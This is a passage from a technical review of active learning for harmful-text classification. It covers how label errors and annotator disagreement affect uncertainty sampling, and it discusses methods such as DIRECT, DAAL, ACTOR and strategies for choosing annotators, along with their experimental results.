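For ε = 0.01 and α = 1/2, active learning needs about a tenth as many labels as random sampling. Hanneke and Yang's paper shows, surprisingly, that under Tsybakov noise active learning needs fewer labels than random sampling for every family of classifiers with finite d once ε is small enough, including families for which it has no worst-case advantage when labels are clean.

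Unlike uncertainty sampling, their method stops requesting labels for a group of texts if too many labels fail to produce a clear majority. This makes sense because a mistake on a nearly even split adds little error. If 51% of people call a text harmful, predicting "harmless" contradicts only two more people in a hundred than predicting "harmful" does. Uncertainty sampling continues to give these texts high scores.

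### Disagreement-based active learning

Many of these results concern disagreement-based active learning, where "disagreement" means disagreement between candidate classifiers, not between annotators.

When labels are clean, the learner keeps every candidate that fits all the labels so far, and requests a label only for a text on which at least two of those candidates disagree. If texts up to 40 are known to be harmless and texts from 64 upwards harmful, the remaining candidates are the thresholds between 40 and 64. The learner skips a text at 20 because all these thresholds classify it as harmless. It requests a label for a text at 45, even if annotators would all agree on it.

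When labels are noisy, an active learner that works by eliminating candidate classifiers can't reject one for a single contradiction, so it waits until a candidate has made so many more mistakes than the best one that chance can't explain the gap. According to Hanneke's 2011 paper, an early algorithm of this type, A² (agnostic active), provably never improves much more slowly than random sampling.

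How much labeling the method saves depends on how quickly the candidate classifiers' region of disagreement shrinks. The disagreement coefficient measures this by taking all candidates within a distance r of the best one and dividing the share of texts on which they disagree by r. Thresholds within one point of the best disagree over two points of the scale, so the coefficient is 2. The coefficient is much larger for narrow bands. A one-point band can lie anywhere on the scale, so candidates that each differ from the best on only 2% of texts can together disagree over the whole scale.

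For years, general guarantees for agnostic active learning included this coefficient or something like it, so they showed savings only in restricted cases. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed it from the main term of the bound. With noisy labels, the best active method now has a guaranteed advantage over passive learning for every family of classifiers, by a factor proportional to ν. This settles a question that had been open for about two decades, but the guarantee applies to a new algorithm, not to uncertainty sampling.

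Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed a more practical safeguard. Their method selects each text with some probability, which is higher when good candidate classifiers differ more in their predictions. It then weights each label by one over that probability. A text with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten texts if the learner selects it, so the weighted sample still represents the whole pool. If the probability never falls below some minimum, the learner eventually finds the best classifier in its family, whatever the noise. Uncertainty sampling does not ensure this, because it can ignore some texts indefinitely, as the learner with the misplaced threshold ignored those between 50 and 52.

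In tests on existing datasets, a version of this method had an error rate of 9.0% on spam detection after requesting 44% of the labels, compared with 8.9% for training on all of them. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, it requested 75% of the labels and had an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 13.0% for full training. The researchers added no label errors, so these figures show the safeguard's drawbacks under ordinary conditions, not how well it handles noise.

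### How the savings from uncertainty sampling depend on error

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, analysed the data efficiency of uncertainty sampling, which they defined as the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given error rate divided by the number uncertainty sampling needs. A data efficiency of 3 means that uncertainty sampling needs a third as many labels.

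Their argument applies to logistic regression. If the model gives a text a probability p of being harmful, a label on that text contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at the boundary, where p = 0.5, and only about 0.02 at p = 0.98. Uncertainty sampling collects labels worth about 0.25 each, and random sampling collects labels worth the average of p(1 − p) over the pool. Data efficiency is therefore about

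0.25 / E[p(1 − p)]

To link this to error, let q be the smaller of p and 1 − p. If the model's probabilities are accurate, q is also its chance of being wrong on that text. Since q is at most one half, q(1 − q) lies between q/2 and q. The average of p(1 − p) must then lie between half the model's error rate and the whole of it, which gives

1 / (4 × error) < data efficiency < 1 / (2 × error)

| Final error rate | Data efficiency |
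|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5 to 25 |
| 5% | 5 to 10 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 2.5 |

The error rate here is the error the model would reach with unlimited labels, measured against labels of the same quality. Annotation errors and human label variation both raise it. If they raise it from 5% to 20%, the expected saving falls from at least fivefold to at most 2.5-fold. The maximum saving under the agnostic bounds is also inversely proportional to the error rate, although Mussmann and Liang derived their result differently.

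The formula relies on strong assumptions. It describes what happens as the number of labels grows without limit, for a simplified version of uncertainty sampling that selects texts in one step and draws a small share of them at random. The narrow range also requires the data to be symmetric across the boundary. The formula assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate, but random noise makes them inaccurate far from the boundary, where logistic regression predicts values close to 0 and 1 although a fixed share of the labels is still wrong.

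Mussmann and Liang also compared the two methods on 21 public datasets, each with at least 10,000 examples. They started with 100 random labels and stopped at 1,000. Data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with one over the final error rate, and it was at least 3 on every dataset where the error was below 10%. However, they did not vary label noise within a dataset, and the high-error datasets may have been hard for logistic regression for reasons unrelated to annotation. We therefore can't tell from the correlation what would happen if annotators became less accurate.

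### Adding errors on purpose

Uy did vary the noise, in the experiment that separated exposure to wrong labels from their location. It used three datasets of numerical measurements, none of them text:

- 569 breast tumours, to be classified as malignant or benign
- 1,372 banknotes, to be sorted into two classes
- 19,020 signals from a gamma-ray telescope, to be separated from background events

For each dataset, Uy ran uncertainty sampling and random sampling 100 times in matched pairs. Both methods had the same starting labels, pool and planted errors, so they differed only in which examples they selected. Each run began with 20 correct labels and added five labels at a time, up to 120. Uy trained a logistic regression classifier and averaged its balanced accuracy, which is the mean of its accuracy on the two classes, over the whole run.

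The error rate across the pool ranged from 0 to 30%. The noise was random in one condition and depended on each example's difficulty in the other, where no example had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label. A separate model, trained on the clean labels, identified the examples near the boundary.

With correct labels, uncertainty sampling was better on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Gain in balanced accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
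|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 1.77 | 1.47 to 2.11 |
| Banknotes | 1.45 | 1.28 to 1.64 |
| Telescope signals | 1.09 | 0.44 to 1.70 |

On the tumour data, difficulty-dependent noise reduced the gain by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random noise did at error rates from 2.5% to 20%. The difference was no longer clear at 25% and 30%, and it wasn't clear at any error rate on the banknote and telescope data. Averaged over a run, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling on every dataset and at every error rate, but on the tumour data with 30% difficulty-dependent noise, its lead was no longer clear by the 120th label.

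The ceiling of 45% probably explains part of the pattern. Suppose the average difficulty in a pool is 0.2 on Uy's scale from 0 to 1. At an overall error rate of 10%, the easiest examples then have a 2% chance of a wrong label and the hardest about 42%. At an overall rate of 30%, the chances are 27% and 43%, which is not very different from random noise. The high rates are therefore a weak test of difficulty-dependent errors. The experiment also never includes an example that most annotators get wrong.

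To test whether the location of errors matters, Uy gave uncertainty sampling random errors at a higher rate, so that it had about the same share of wrong labels as under difficulty-dependent noise. If errors near the boundary do extra damage, performance should be worse when errors are concentrated there. After correcting for the number of tests, Uy found no clear sign of this on any dataset. On the telescope data, the concentrated errors did less harm, by 1.38 points at an error rate of 10% and 1.89 points at 15%. Uy matched only the average share of errors at the end of the runs, so the test could have missed some effect of location.

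These results are encouraging for uncertainty sampling, but the starting conditions favoured it because the 20 initial labels were always correct, whereas a real seed set may well contain mistakes. The gain also depended on the labelling budget. In a longer run on clean tumour data, the gain peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and had fallen to 0.27 points with 400.

On the telescope data, the choice of metric mattered more than the noise. After 120 clean labels, uncertainty sampling was 1.12 points ahead on balanced accuracy, but it found fewer of the real signals when the false-alarm rate had to be low.

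| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Change in share of real signals found (points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | −3.20 |
| 2% | −5.19 |
| 5% | −8.31 |
| 10% | −9.23 |

Balanced accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary each example falls, while detection at a low false alarm rate depends on how well the model ranks the examples it is most confident about. Uncertainty sampling collects few labels for those confident examples. A platform that removes posts automatically usually needs a low false alarm rate, so it could adopt active learning because of its balanced accuracy and end up with a worse filter. Uy found this reversal on only one of the three datasets, where the class to be detected made up 65% of the examples, so it may not occur when harmful posts are rare.

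### Errors combined with rare classes

Label errors do more damage when harmful texts are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber correct "harmful" labels. If 5% of the texts in a pool are harmful and annotators mislabel 20% of texts at random, only about one in six of the "harmful" labels is correct. Real annotators make far fewer errors on ordinary conversation, so the problem is usually milder.

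*Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIRECT, a selection method for data with both a rare class and label errors. A model trained on few examples of the rare class often places its boundary badly. Most texts with a predicted probability near 0.5 may then belong to the common class, so uncertainty sampling, which selects those texts, finds few rare examples. DIRECT looks for a better cutoff than 0.5 and selects texts near it.

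1. **Rank.** The current model scores every example in the pool, and the method sorts them by score. This turns the search for a boundary into the task of finding a threshold on a line.
2. **Search.** The method keeps a range of plausible thresholds and requests labels for examples drawn at random from within it. It counts how many labels each possible threshold would get wrong, and narrows the range around those with the fewest mistakes.
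3. **Select.** It spends the other half of the round's labels on the examples closest to the best threshold.

With more than two classes, it repeats this for each class against all the others.

Counting mistakes makes DIRECT's search more robust to wrong labels than binary search. When the true threshold is 50 and an annotator wrongly labels the text at severity 52 harmless, DIRECT adds one mistake to the true threshold's count instead of excluding it. If the range still includes the texts at 50.5, 51 and 51.5, and annotators correctly label all three harmful, a threshold just above 52 has three mistakes, while the true threshold still has one.

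Nuggehalli and colleagues tested the active learning method DIRECT on image datasets in which some classes were much rarer than others. They replaced 10%, 15% or 20% of the labels at random and averaged the results over four runs. The clearest comparison used a two-class version of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images. Without noise, DIRECT was slightly worse than GALAXY, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. With 20% noise, the existing active learning methods did worse than random sampling, while DIRECT needed less than 40% as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

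Uncertainty sampling failed at 20% random noise in Nuggehalli and colleagues' experiment but kept its average advantage at 30% in Uy's. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Nuggehalli and colleagues used neural networks, images and rare classes, and their runs did not begin with labels guaranteed to be correct. Harmful text is often rare too, which is a reason to take the less favourable result seriously. Because the errors were random, the test still gives little evidence about difficult texts. DIRECT also takes half of its labels from near a boundary, where errors that depend on difficulty would be most common.

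### Allowing for errors when choosing the next example

DIRECT suits projects with plenty of labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) studies projects with only a few labels per class. It cites evidence that uncertainty sampling works best with hundreds of labels per class and can do worse than random sampling with a handful. Kirk and colleagues' results on abuse suggest that a pre-trained model with two classes needs fewer, since uncertainty sampling was already helping within the first few hundred labels in total.

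With very few labels, a common alternative is to choose typical examples that together cover the pool. ProbCover, the method that Shafir and colleagues used most, represents each image as a point, with similar images close together. It selects the image with the most neighbours within a fixed distance, marks those neighbours as covered, and then moves to the next dense area. A wrong label is harmful here because the method treats the whole neighbourhood as covered even though its only label is wrong.

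Their noise-aware version checks the labels as it goes.

1. It collects a small batch of labels, as many as there are classes.
2. A filter marks the labels that look wrong. One of the filters trains several simple classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and marks a label if fewer than half of them agree with it.
3. The method treats the neighbourhoods of suspicious labels as still uncovered, so it can select another image from the same area.
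4. It repeats these steps until the annotation budget runs out.

Shafir and colleagues' method doesn't send the suspicious image back for relabeling, because they assume that the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake and that the pool contains similar images that can replace it. They accept that relabeling could be worthwhile with several annotators.

When errors cluster on difficult examples, labelling more examples from the same neighbourhood may only produce more wrong labels. A weighted version therefore gives lower priority to areas around suspicious labels. If the filter estimates that 40% of labels are wrong, an uncovered neighbour in such an area counts as 0.6 of a normal one.

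The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on 50 classes from ImageNet, with artificial errors in up to 80% of the labels. They increased the labeling budget with the error rate to keep the expected number of correct labels the same. Four correct labels for each of 100 classes took 400 labels without noise, 800 at a 50% error rate and 2,000 at 80%. Noise-aware selection generally outperformed ProbCover. It also did so with a hypothetical perfect filter at error rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, so the benefit did not depend on one particular filter. With 100 classes, active learning can tolerate an error rate above one half because the wrong labels are spread over 99 other classes, and the correct class still gets more labels than any other. With two classes, the same error rate would make the wrong label more common than the correct one.

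Two further tests used naturally occurring label errors. CIFAR-100N has human labels, 40.2% of which are wrong according to the dataset's original labels. The weighted version generally did best there, by a small margin. Clothing1M contains pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text and an estimated error rate of 38%. The filter could not estimate this rate accurately, so the researchers supplied it. On this dataset, training on all the labels worked better than discarding the suspicious ones.

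Shafir and colleagues also tested whether human labeling errors cluster, by using the 20 most similar images to predict whether each label in CIFAR-100N was wrong. The predictions were right about 65% of the time. A rule that always guessed "correct" would score 60%, so the clustering looks weaker than their comparison with an expected 50% suggests.

Nuggehalli and colleagues (2023) and Shafir and colleagues (2025) both say that research on active learning with neural networks has rarely covered label noise. Their own experiments used only images. Noise-aware selection assumes that close neighbours belong to the same class, an assumption that would fail more often with harmful text than with images. "Set fire to Fox News" and the same tweet with "(metaphorically)" added differ by one word, and a model may place them close together, although a policy on threats could well treat them differently.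 A filter that compares each label with those of similar texts might then mark a correct label as an error. It could also mark as an error the label from the one annotator who recognises a coded slur, because the labels on similar posts would mostly come from people who missed it.

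## What happens to active learning when annotators hold different views?

When annotators disagree because they hold different views, a classifier can learn to predict the share of annotators who would choose each label instead of picking one label. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, the correct prediction is 0.6. A model that already predicts 0.6 has little left to learn from more labels on that post, but uncertainty sampling will keep selecting it because the prediction's entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

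### Predicting the spread of answers

A predicted split lets the operator of a moderation system weigh false alarms against missed cases differently for each use, as Baumler and colleagues note. A platform might automatically hide posts that at least 90% of people would call hateful, and send those that 50 to 90% would to a moderator. People may also find such predictions more sensible. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, showed 36 people pairs of predictions for 20 texts, one from a model trained on majority votes and one from a model trained on the full spread of annotators' answers. Participants generally preferred the second model's predictions.

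To teach a classifier the split, developers can treat every annotator's label as a separate training example. Suppose three of five annotators call a post hateful. In logistic regression, where each label pulls on the prediction in proportion to p − y, the five pulls add up to

3(p − 1) + 2p = 5p − 3

This is zero at p = 0.6, so together the labels move the prediction towards the annotators' split. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets and got the best results from separate labels and soft labels.

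In the task that Baumler and colleagues define, a learner with a fixed annotation budget tries to minimise

E[JSD(f(x), P(y | x))]

Here f(x) is the model's predicted distribution for text x, P(y | x) is the distribution of people's answers, and the average runs over texts. Each request returns one answer drawn from P(y | x), so two requests about the same text can return different labels without anyone making a mistake. When people disagree about a text, driving the model's entropy to zero on it would make the prediction worse. Gruber and colleagues conclude that classic entropy sampling is unsuitable when human labels vary, because a high-entropy prediction can be correct.

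BALD looks like a natural remedy because it should give a low score to a text on which every plausible model predicts the same split. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared BALD with entropy sampling and random sampling on GoEmotions, a collection of comments labelled with emotions, running each method three times. Accuracy collapsed with BALD but stayed stable with the other two. The paper attributes the collapse to BALD concentrating on rare emotions. This is plausible because epistemic uncertainty is naturally high where a model has seen few training examples, as *Active Learning to Guide Labeling Efforts for Question Difficulty Estimation* (2024) explains. The experiment is weak evidence on whether a better version of BALD could learn the split, because it used a plain version that doesn't try to vary the texts within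 a batch and measured accuracy instead of the match with annotators' answers.

### When entropy sampling loses to random sampling

Baumler and colleagues compared entropy sampling with random sampling on the "dehumanize", "respect" and "genocide" questions from Measuring Hate Speech and on Wikipedia toxicity. To simulate annotators, they drew one of a text's stored labels at random whenever a method selected that text for labeling. They retrained RoBERTa-base, a small pre-trained language model from 2019, after every ten labels and averaged the results over five runs.

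On "dehumanize", where annotators disagree most often, entropy sampling's predictions were clearly further from people's answers than random sampling's. Entropy sampling did better on "genocide", where annotators disagree least often, but this result is less secure because the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent. According to the appendix, random sampling reached the same divergence and accuracy with fewer labels, and entropy sampling was ahead only on macro-F1. Most "genocide" labels are at one end of the scale, and the researchers suspect this imbalance explains the pattern. Entropy sampling may have helped mainly by finding the rare classes, as it seems to have done in Kirk and colleagues' experiments on rare abuse.

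Comparing two questions can't establish that disagreement caused the difference, since the questions also differ in other ways. Baumler and colleagues ran a better test by keeping the question fixed, using "respect", and changing the pool. With the full pool, random sampling did better than entropy sampling. When the pool contained only texts whose annotators all agreed, and the learner requested all the labels on a text at once, entropy sampling did better. When the learner requested labels one at a time from this smaller pool, entropy sampling did better early on, but the final results did not differ significantly. This is fairly good evidence that contested texts are what hurts entropy sampling, although removing them probably also leaves a pool of clearer and more extreme posts.

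On "respect", training on majority votes instead of separate labels worsened the divergence by 6.25% and lowered macro-F1 by 7.4% with random sampling. With entropy sampling, it worsened the divergence by 14.4% and lowered macro-F1 by 10.6%. By the end of training, the choice between separate labels and majority votes mattered more than how the learner had selected the texts.

### Disagreement Aware Active Learning

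Baumler and colleagues' own method, Disagreement Aware Active Learning (DAAL), looks for texts on which the model is too certain or not certain enough. Suppose the pool contains these three posts.

| Post | Model's entropy (bits) | Entropy of people's answers (bits) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult the model has not learned to recognise | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Contested joke, model predicts a near-even split | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
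| Contested joke, model is confident | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Entropy sampling would choose the joke with the near-even prediction. DAAL would first choose the plain insult, where a label should make the model more confident, and then the joke on which the model is too confident. The entropy of people's answers is unknown for unlabelled texts, so DAAL has to estimate it.

1. **Collect several labels on a few texts.** The learner draws about 100 texts at random and buys several labels on each, about three in the hate speech experiments.
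2. **Train an entropy predictor.** The entropy of the labels on each of these texts becomes the target for a second model, which learns to estimate it from the text alone.
3. **Train the classifier.** It learns from all the labels bought so far, including those from the random texts.
4. **Score the pool.** For each text, the learner calculates |H(f(x)) − h(x)|, where H(f(x)) is the entropy of the classifier's prediction and h(x) is the entropy predictor's estimate for people.
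5. **Buy one label.** It goes to the text with the largest gap, which may already have a label. The learner then returns to training the classifier, until the annotation budget runs out.

If people agreed on every text, h(x) would be zero everywhere and DAAL would be ordinary entropy sampling.

On Wikipedia toxicity, DAAL at first chose almost entirely texts on which the classifier was less certain than people, and later chose mostly texts on which it was too certain. In the second half of the run, about two-thirds of its requests were for another label on a text that already had one, mostly texts with high predicted disagreement. This order makes sense because a text that everyone reads the same way needs only one label.

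DAAL's score can miss badly wrong predictions because it compares only how spread out people's labels and the model's prediction are, measured by entropy. If 80% of people call a post harmful and the model gives it a 0.2 probability of harm, both entropies are 0.72 bits. The gap is zero, so the score gives no reason to request a label.

The entropy predictor also inherits the bias of entropies calculated from few labels. On a five-point scale, the entropy of three labels can't exceed log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, although the true entropy is 2.32 bits when people are divided evenly over all five points. An entropy predictor trained on three labels per text would underestimate the entropy of the most contested texts, and DAAL might then request labels for texts where annotator disagreement justifies the model's uncertainty. In Baumler and colleagues' tests on toxicity, the entropy predictor performed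 well with five labels per text and got worse with fewer. They suggest five labels per text as a reasonable limit.

### How many labels DAAL saves

On "dehumanize", DAAL reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.225 after about 566 labels. The best alternative, random sampling with one label per request, needed 1,022. About 300 of DAAL's labels were for randomly drawn texts used for the entropy predictor, so the method still relies heavily on random sampling.

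For each task, Baumler and colleagues found the point at which DAAL came within 5% of its best divergence, then counted how many labels the other methods needed to reach the same level. The table gives these counts as multiples of DAAL's. "Single" means one label per request, "batched" means all the available labels on a text at once, and ">" means the method never reached that level during the experiment.

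| Task | Random, single | Random, batched | Entropy, single | Entropy, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dehumanize" | 1.80 | 2.05 | > 2.32 | > 7.60 |
| "Respect" | 1.25 | 1.44 | > 1.47 | 3.52 |
| "Genocide" | > 1.25 | > 4.20 | > 1.28 | > 2.80 |
| Toxicity, up to 10 labels per text | > 1.20 | 1.46 | > 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Toxicity, up to 5 labels per text | > 1.25 | > 4.18 | > 1.36 | 0.90 |

The best alternative for each task needed, on average, at least 1.23 times as many labels as DAAL. Baumler and colleagues also tried BADGE, an established method that picks texts the model is uncertain about and that differ from one another. Its final divergence was 28% worse than the strongest baseline's on "respect" and 7% worse on "dehumanize".

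Toxicity is the exception, because batched entropy sampling needed slightly fewer labels than DAAL there and also beat random sampling. Annotators disagree about toxicity as often as about "respect", but on "respect" entropy sampling lost to random sampling, so the level of disagreement can't be the only factor in whether entropy sampling works.

How the disagreement is distributed may matter too. On toxicity, most labels are either "neutral" or "toxic", while on "respect" people use the whole scale. A dispute between two neighbouring grades is closer to the ordinary boundary problem that entropy sampling was meant for. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differ in the source of the texts and the number of labels per text. Baumler and colleagues point to the number of labels. In their tests, DAAL did somewhat better relative to entropy sampling with three labels per text, but a limit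 of five did not remove the exception.

The savings may be smaller in practice. The researchers tried several budgets for the entropy predictor and reported the best one, which a real project could not find without buying extra labels. The stored labels had also passed quality checks. With careless annotators, the entropy predictor would learn where people make mistakes as well as where they hold different views, and DAAL would train the classifier to reproduce both. Baumler and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that 67.9% of the annotators in their hate speech data were straight, cisgender and white, while only 0.4% of the texts targeted that group. Even a classifier that predicted these annotators' answers perfectly could misrepresent the people hate speech targets.

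### One output per annotator

Gruber and colleagues point out that a task can be subjective even when each annotator is consistent and would always give the same answer to the same text. If a model predicts each annotator's answers separately, each combination of text and annotator again has one right answer, so reducing uncertainty becomes a sensible goal even on texts that annotators disagree about.

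*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) bases an active learning method on this idea. Its classifier has a shared language model and a separate output, called a head, for each annotator. Each label trains the shared model and the head of the annotator who gave it. The classifier predicts the majority label by taking a vote among its heads.

Wang and Plank tested random selection and four selection scores:

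- Individual-level entropy is the entropy of one head's prediction. It selects a text together with the annotator whose answer the model finds hardest to predict.
- Group-level entropy combines the outputs of all the heads and takes the entropy of the result.
- Vote variance measures how evenly the heads' votes divide.
- The mixed score adds individual-level and group-level entropy.

These scores can favour different texts. Suppose six heads each give one post a 0.52 probability of hate, while for another post three heads give 0.95 and three give 0.05. The table calculates group-level entropy from the average probability, which is a simplification of how Wang and Plank combine the heads.

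| Heads' predictions | Individual-level entropy (bits) | Group-level entropy (bits) | Vote variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.52 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Three at 0.95, three at 0.05 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.25 |

An active learner that uses individual-level entropy selects the post for which the model can't predict any annotator's label, while one that uses vote variance selects the post for which the model confidently predicts that annotators will split into two camps. Group-level entropy is nearly the same for both posts.

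Group-level entropy and vote variance can be used to select texts but not annotators, so the team still has to decide whom to ask. In a preliminary comparison with the same number of labels, asking every available annotator about fewer texts generally worked better than asking one random annotator about more texts.

Wang and Plank ran their experiments on two hate speech datasets with existing labels. One has 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people. The other is the Gab Hate Corpus, where each post has labels from at least three of 18 annotators. The model with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best models with a single output. It was much better at indicating which texts people disagreed about, as Davani and colleagues had found without active learning.

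Performance levelled off after about 25 of 90 rounds, when the learner had used around 30% of the labels, so Wang and Plank report savings of up to 70%. Performance at that point did not exactly match full training. With vote variance, for example, the F1 score against majority labels was 52.3, compared with 55.8 with all the labels. On the Gab Hate Corpus, none of the selection scores differed obviously from random selection in predicting the majority label, so a team that stopped early with random selection would apparently have saved about as much.

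Which score worked best depended on the dataset. Vote variance and group-level entropy worked well on the Brexit tweets, whereas individual-level entropy worked well only on the Gab posts. Wang and Plank recommend group-level entropy because it did reasonably well on both, although random selection led to slightly better predictions of disagreement on the tweets. They don't know why the results differ between the datasets.

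A separate head for each annotator suits a small, stable team whose members the project can identify and ask again. It would not suit Measuring Hate Speech, because the 57,980 labels that Baumler and colleagues used came from 7,807 people, who gave about seven each. Wang and Plank also do not establish whether the predicted disagreement would match the disagreement among a different group of people.

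*PALS* (Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues, 2023) also models individuals, but to build a personalised classifier that predicts how each reader will perceive a text. It has readers label texts that should reveal the most about their preferences, rather than random ones. On Wikipedia comments labelled for aggression and toxicity and a dataset of unhealthy conversations, choosing texts by how controversial they were cut the data needed to 25–40% of the original amount.

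### Choosing whom to ask

When a project can afford only one or two labels on a text, the choice of annotator affects which views the model learns. With random choice, most labels come from people who hold the majority view. van der Meer and colleagues argue that this is unfair in tasks such as hate speech, and borrow from the philosopher John Rawls the principle that a fair arrangement does the best it can for the worst-off. Their method first selects texts, either at random or by entropy, and then selects one annotator for each text. They compared random choice of annotator with three strategies:

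- **Label minority** finds the class with the fewest labels so far and asks the available annotator who has used that class most.
- **Semantic diversity** asks the annotator whose earlier texts are least similar to the new one, starting with people who have not labelled anything yet.
- **Representation diversity** describes each annotator by the texts they have labelled and the labels they chose, then asks the one who is least similar to the others.

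All of these use only people's labelling history, not their demographics.

Van der Meer and colleagues used TinyBERT, a very small language model, on DICES, Measuring Hate Speech and tweets labelled for moral themes such as "care". To measure how many labels each method needed, they found the round with the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence on validation data and counted the labels collected by then. The table shows how much smaller that count is than the number of labels in the full training set. Each range covers the four ways of choosing an annotator, and the figures for "respect" and "genocide" come from the paper's appendix.

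| Task | Texts selected at random | Texts selected by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Dehumanize" (high disagreement) | 50–62.5% | 3–7.8% |
| "Respect" (medium) | 18.8% | 4.9% |
| "Genocide" (low) | 1.7–6.3% | 7.9–12.6% |
| Moral "care" | 0.4–1.7% | 1.1–5.6% |

The pattern for the three hate speech questions agrees with Baumler and colleagues' results. Random selection saved more where people disagreed often, and entropy selection saved more where they disagreed least. This isn't fully independent confirmation because the data are the same, though the model and procedure differ.

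These savings aren't measured at equal performance. A run can have its best round early because it learned quickly or because it stopped improving. This matters little on "dehumanize", where every combination had a final divergence between 0.079 and 0.081, only slightly worse than the 0.075 with all the labels. On "care", full training had a divergence of 0.032 and the runs with fewer labels had 0.037 to 0.040, so the small savings came with worse performance.

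On "dehumanize", the choice of annotator seems to have mattered less than the choice of texts. When the researchers collected every label on randomly selected texts, without choosing annotators, they still saved 60.1%. On "care", collecting every label on the highest-entropy texts saved 12.7%, more than any strategy that chose one annotator per text.

### Why the DICES results do not compare ways of selecting texts

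DICES has by far the most labels per text, so it is the best of the three datasets for testing how to choose annotators. However, it can't be used to compare ways of choosing texts, because the batches were too large. The number of texts selected in each round was either 5% of the available labels or the size of the training set, whichever was smaller. Since 5% of the labels came to several thousand and the training set had only 792 conversations (80% of the 990), random selection and entropy both selected all 792 in every round.

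As expected, random and entropy selection give identical results for three of the four ways of choosing annotators. For the fourth, semantic diversity, their F1 scores are 61.0 and 63.1. Both runs used the same texts, so the difference must come from something incidental, such as the order in which the learner processed them. Gaps of about two points between strategies on DICES may therefore mean nothing.

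The reported savings of 30% to 38.2% on DICES also depend on the experiment's design. The learner started with 792 labels and added 792 in each of 50 rounds, so it used about 40,400 of the roughly 57,700 labels in the training set. Any method would therefore show a saving of at least 30%, even if it was still improving in the last round, and representation diversity's saving is exactly 30.0%.

### Measuring how well a model serves the minority

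To find out whether the model represented minority views, van der Meer and colleagues compared its predictions with each annotator's own labels, then averaged the scores of the 10% of annotators for whom it did worst. A better score means a higher F1 or a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence.

A wrong prediction can score well on the worst-off divergence. Suppose 70% of people call a text unsafe. The table shows a prediction's divergence from a single person's answer on each side and from the true split.

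| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Annotator in the majority | Annotator in the minority | True 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The correct prediction gives the minority annotator a worse score than an even prediction does, so a strategy can improve the worst-off score just by making the model exaggerate disagreement. This seems to have happened on DICES. These are the results with texts selected at random.

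| Who labels each conversation | Overall divergence | Worst-off divergence | Worst-off F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 0.100 | 0.453 | 16.7 |
| Label minority | 0.101 | 0.450 | 15.5 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.103 | 0.447 | 16.4 |
| Representation diversity | 0.142 | 0.370 | 16.9 |
| All annotators, on selected conversations | 0.112 | 0.425 | 13.3 |
| Training on every label | 0.105 | 0.479 | 12.3 |

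Representation diversity had the best divergence for the worst-off annotators but the worst divergence overall. Van der Meer and colleagues also sorted conversations into low, medium and high entropy, and checked whether the labels collected so far put each one in the right group. Towards the end of the runs, the labels did so for 64% of conversations with random annotators, 62% with semantic diversity, 57% with label minority and only 17% with representation diversity. Label minority and representation diversity captured disagreement sooner than the others but then overstated it.

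The worst-off F1 scores give little support for seeking out minorities. Choosing one annotator at random for each conversation did as well as the deliberate strategies, within the differences expected by chance. On Measuring Hate Speech, every method scored zero, which is hard to interpret because most annotators in the test set have only one or two labels there, and one wrong prediction can reduce a person's score to zero. Each annotator gave only about seven labels in total, and the test set holds a tenth of the texts.

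### Extensions since 2025

Gruber and colleagues describe, but do not implement, a framework for active learning that properly handles human label variation. The training measure would have to compare distributions, and the selection rule would have to allow the same text to be chosen more than once. The framework would also need a rule for choosing the annotator and a way to separate real variation from errors. They also consider LLM annotators, which can give a whole distribution in one answer where a person usually gives a single label, but they regard the reliability of those distributions as an open question.

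*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) adapts existing methods for correcting LLM annotations to tasks where no single label is right, so that they preserve differences between people's perspectives. It aims to support valid analyses of subjective data rather than to train a better classifier, so it complements DAAL more than it replaces it.

### Careless annotators and minority views

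Separating annotation errors from real differences in view is the least developed part of this work. According to Gruber and colleagues, ACTOR and the method of van der Meer and colleagues treat all label variation as real. If some annotators are careless, a strategy that looks for unusual labels may give them more influence than random selection would.

Suppose 100 annotators are available for all 792 DICES conversations. Three careless annotators click "unsure" every time, and the others click it 5% of the time. After a random first batch, about 8% of the labels are "unsure". If this is the rarest class, the label minority strategy selects one of the three careless annotators for every conversation in the next round, and the share of "unsure" labels rises to 54%. The strategy then moves on to another class, which limits the damage, but "unsure" remains far too common for some time. Van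 der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be overly sensitive to small minorities or noise, and suggest combining it with methods that detect annotation errors, such as Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round of judgements.

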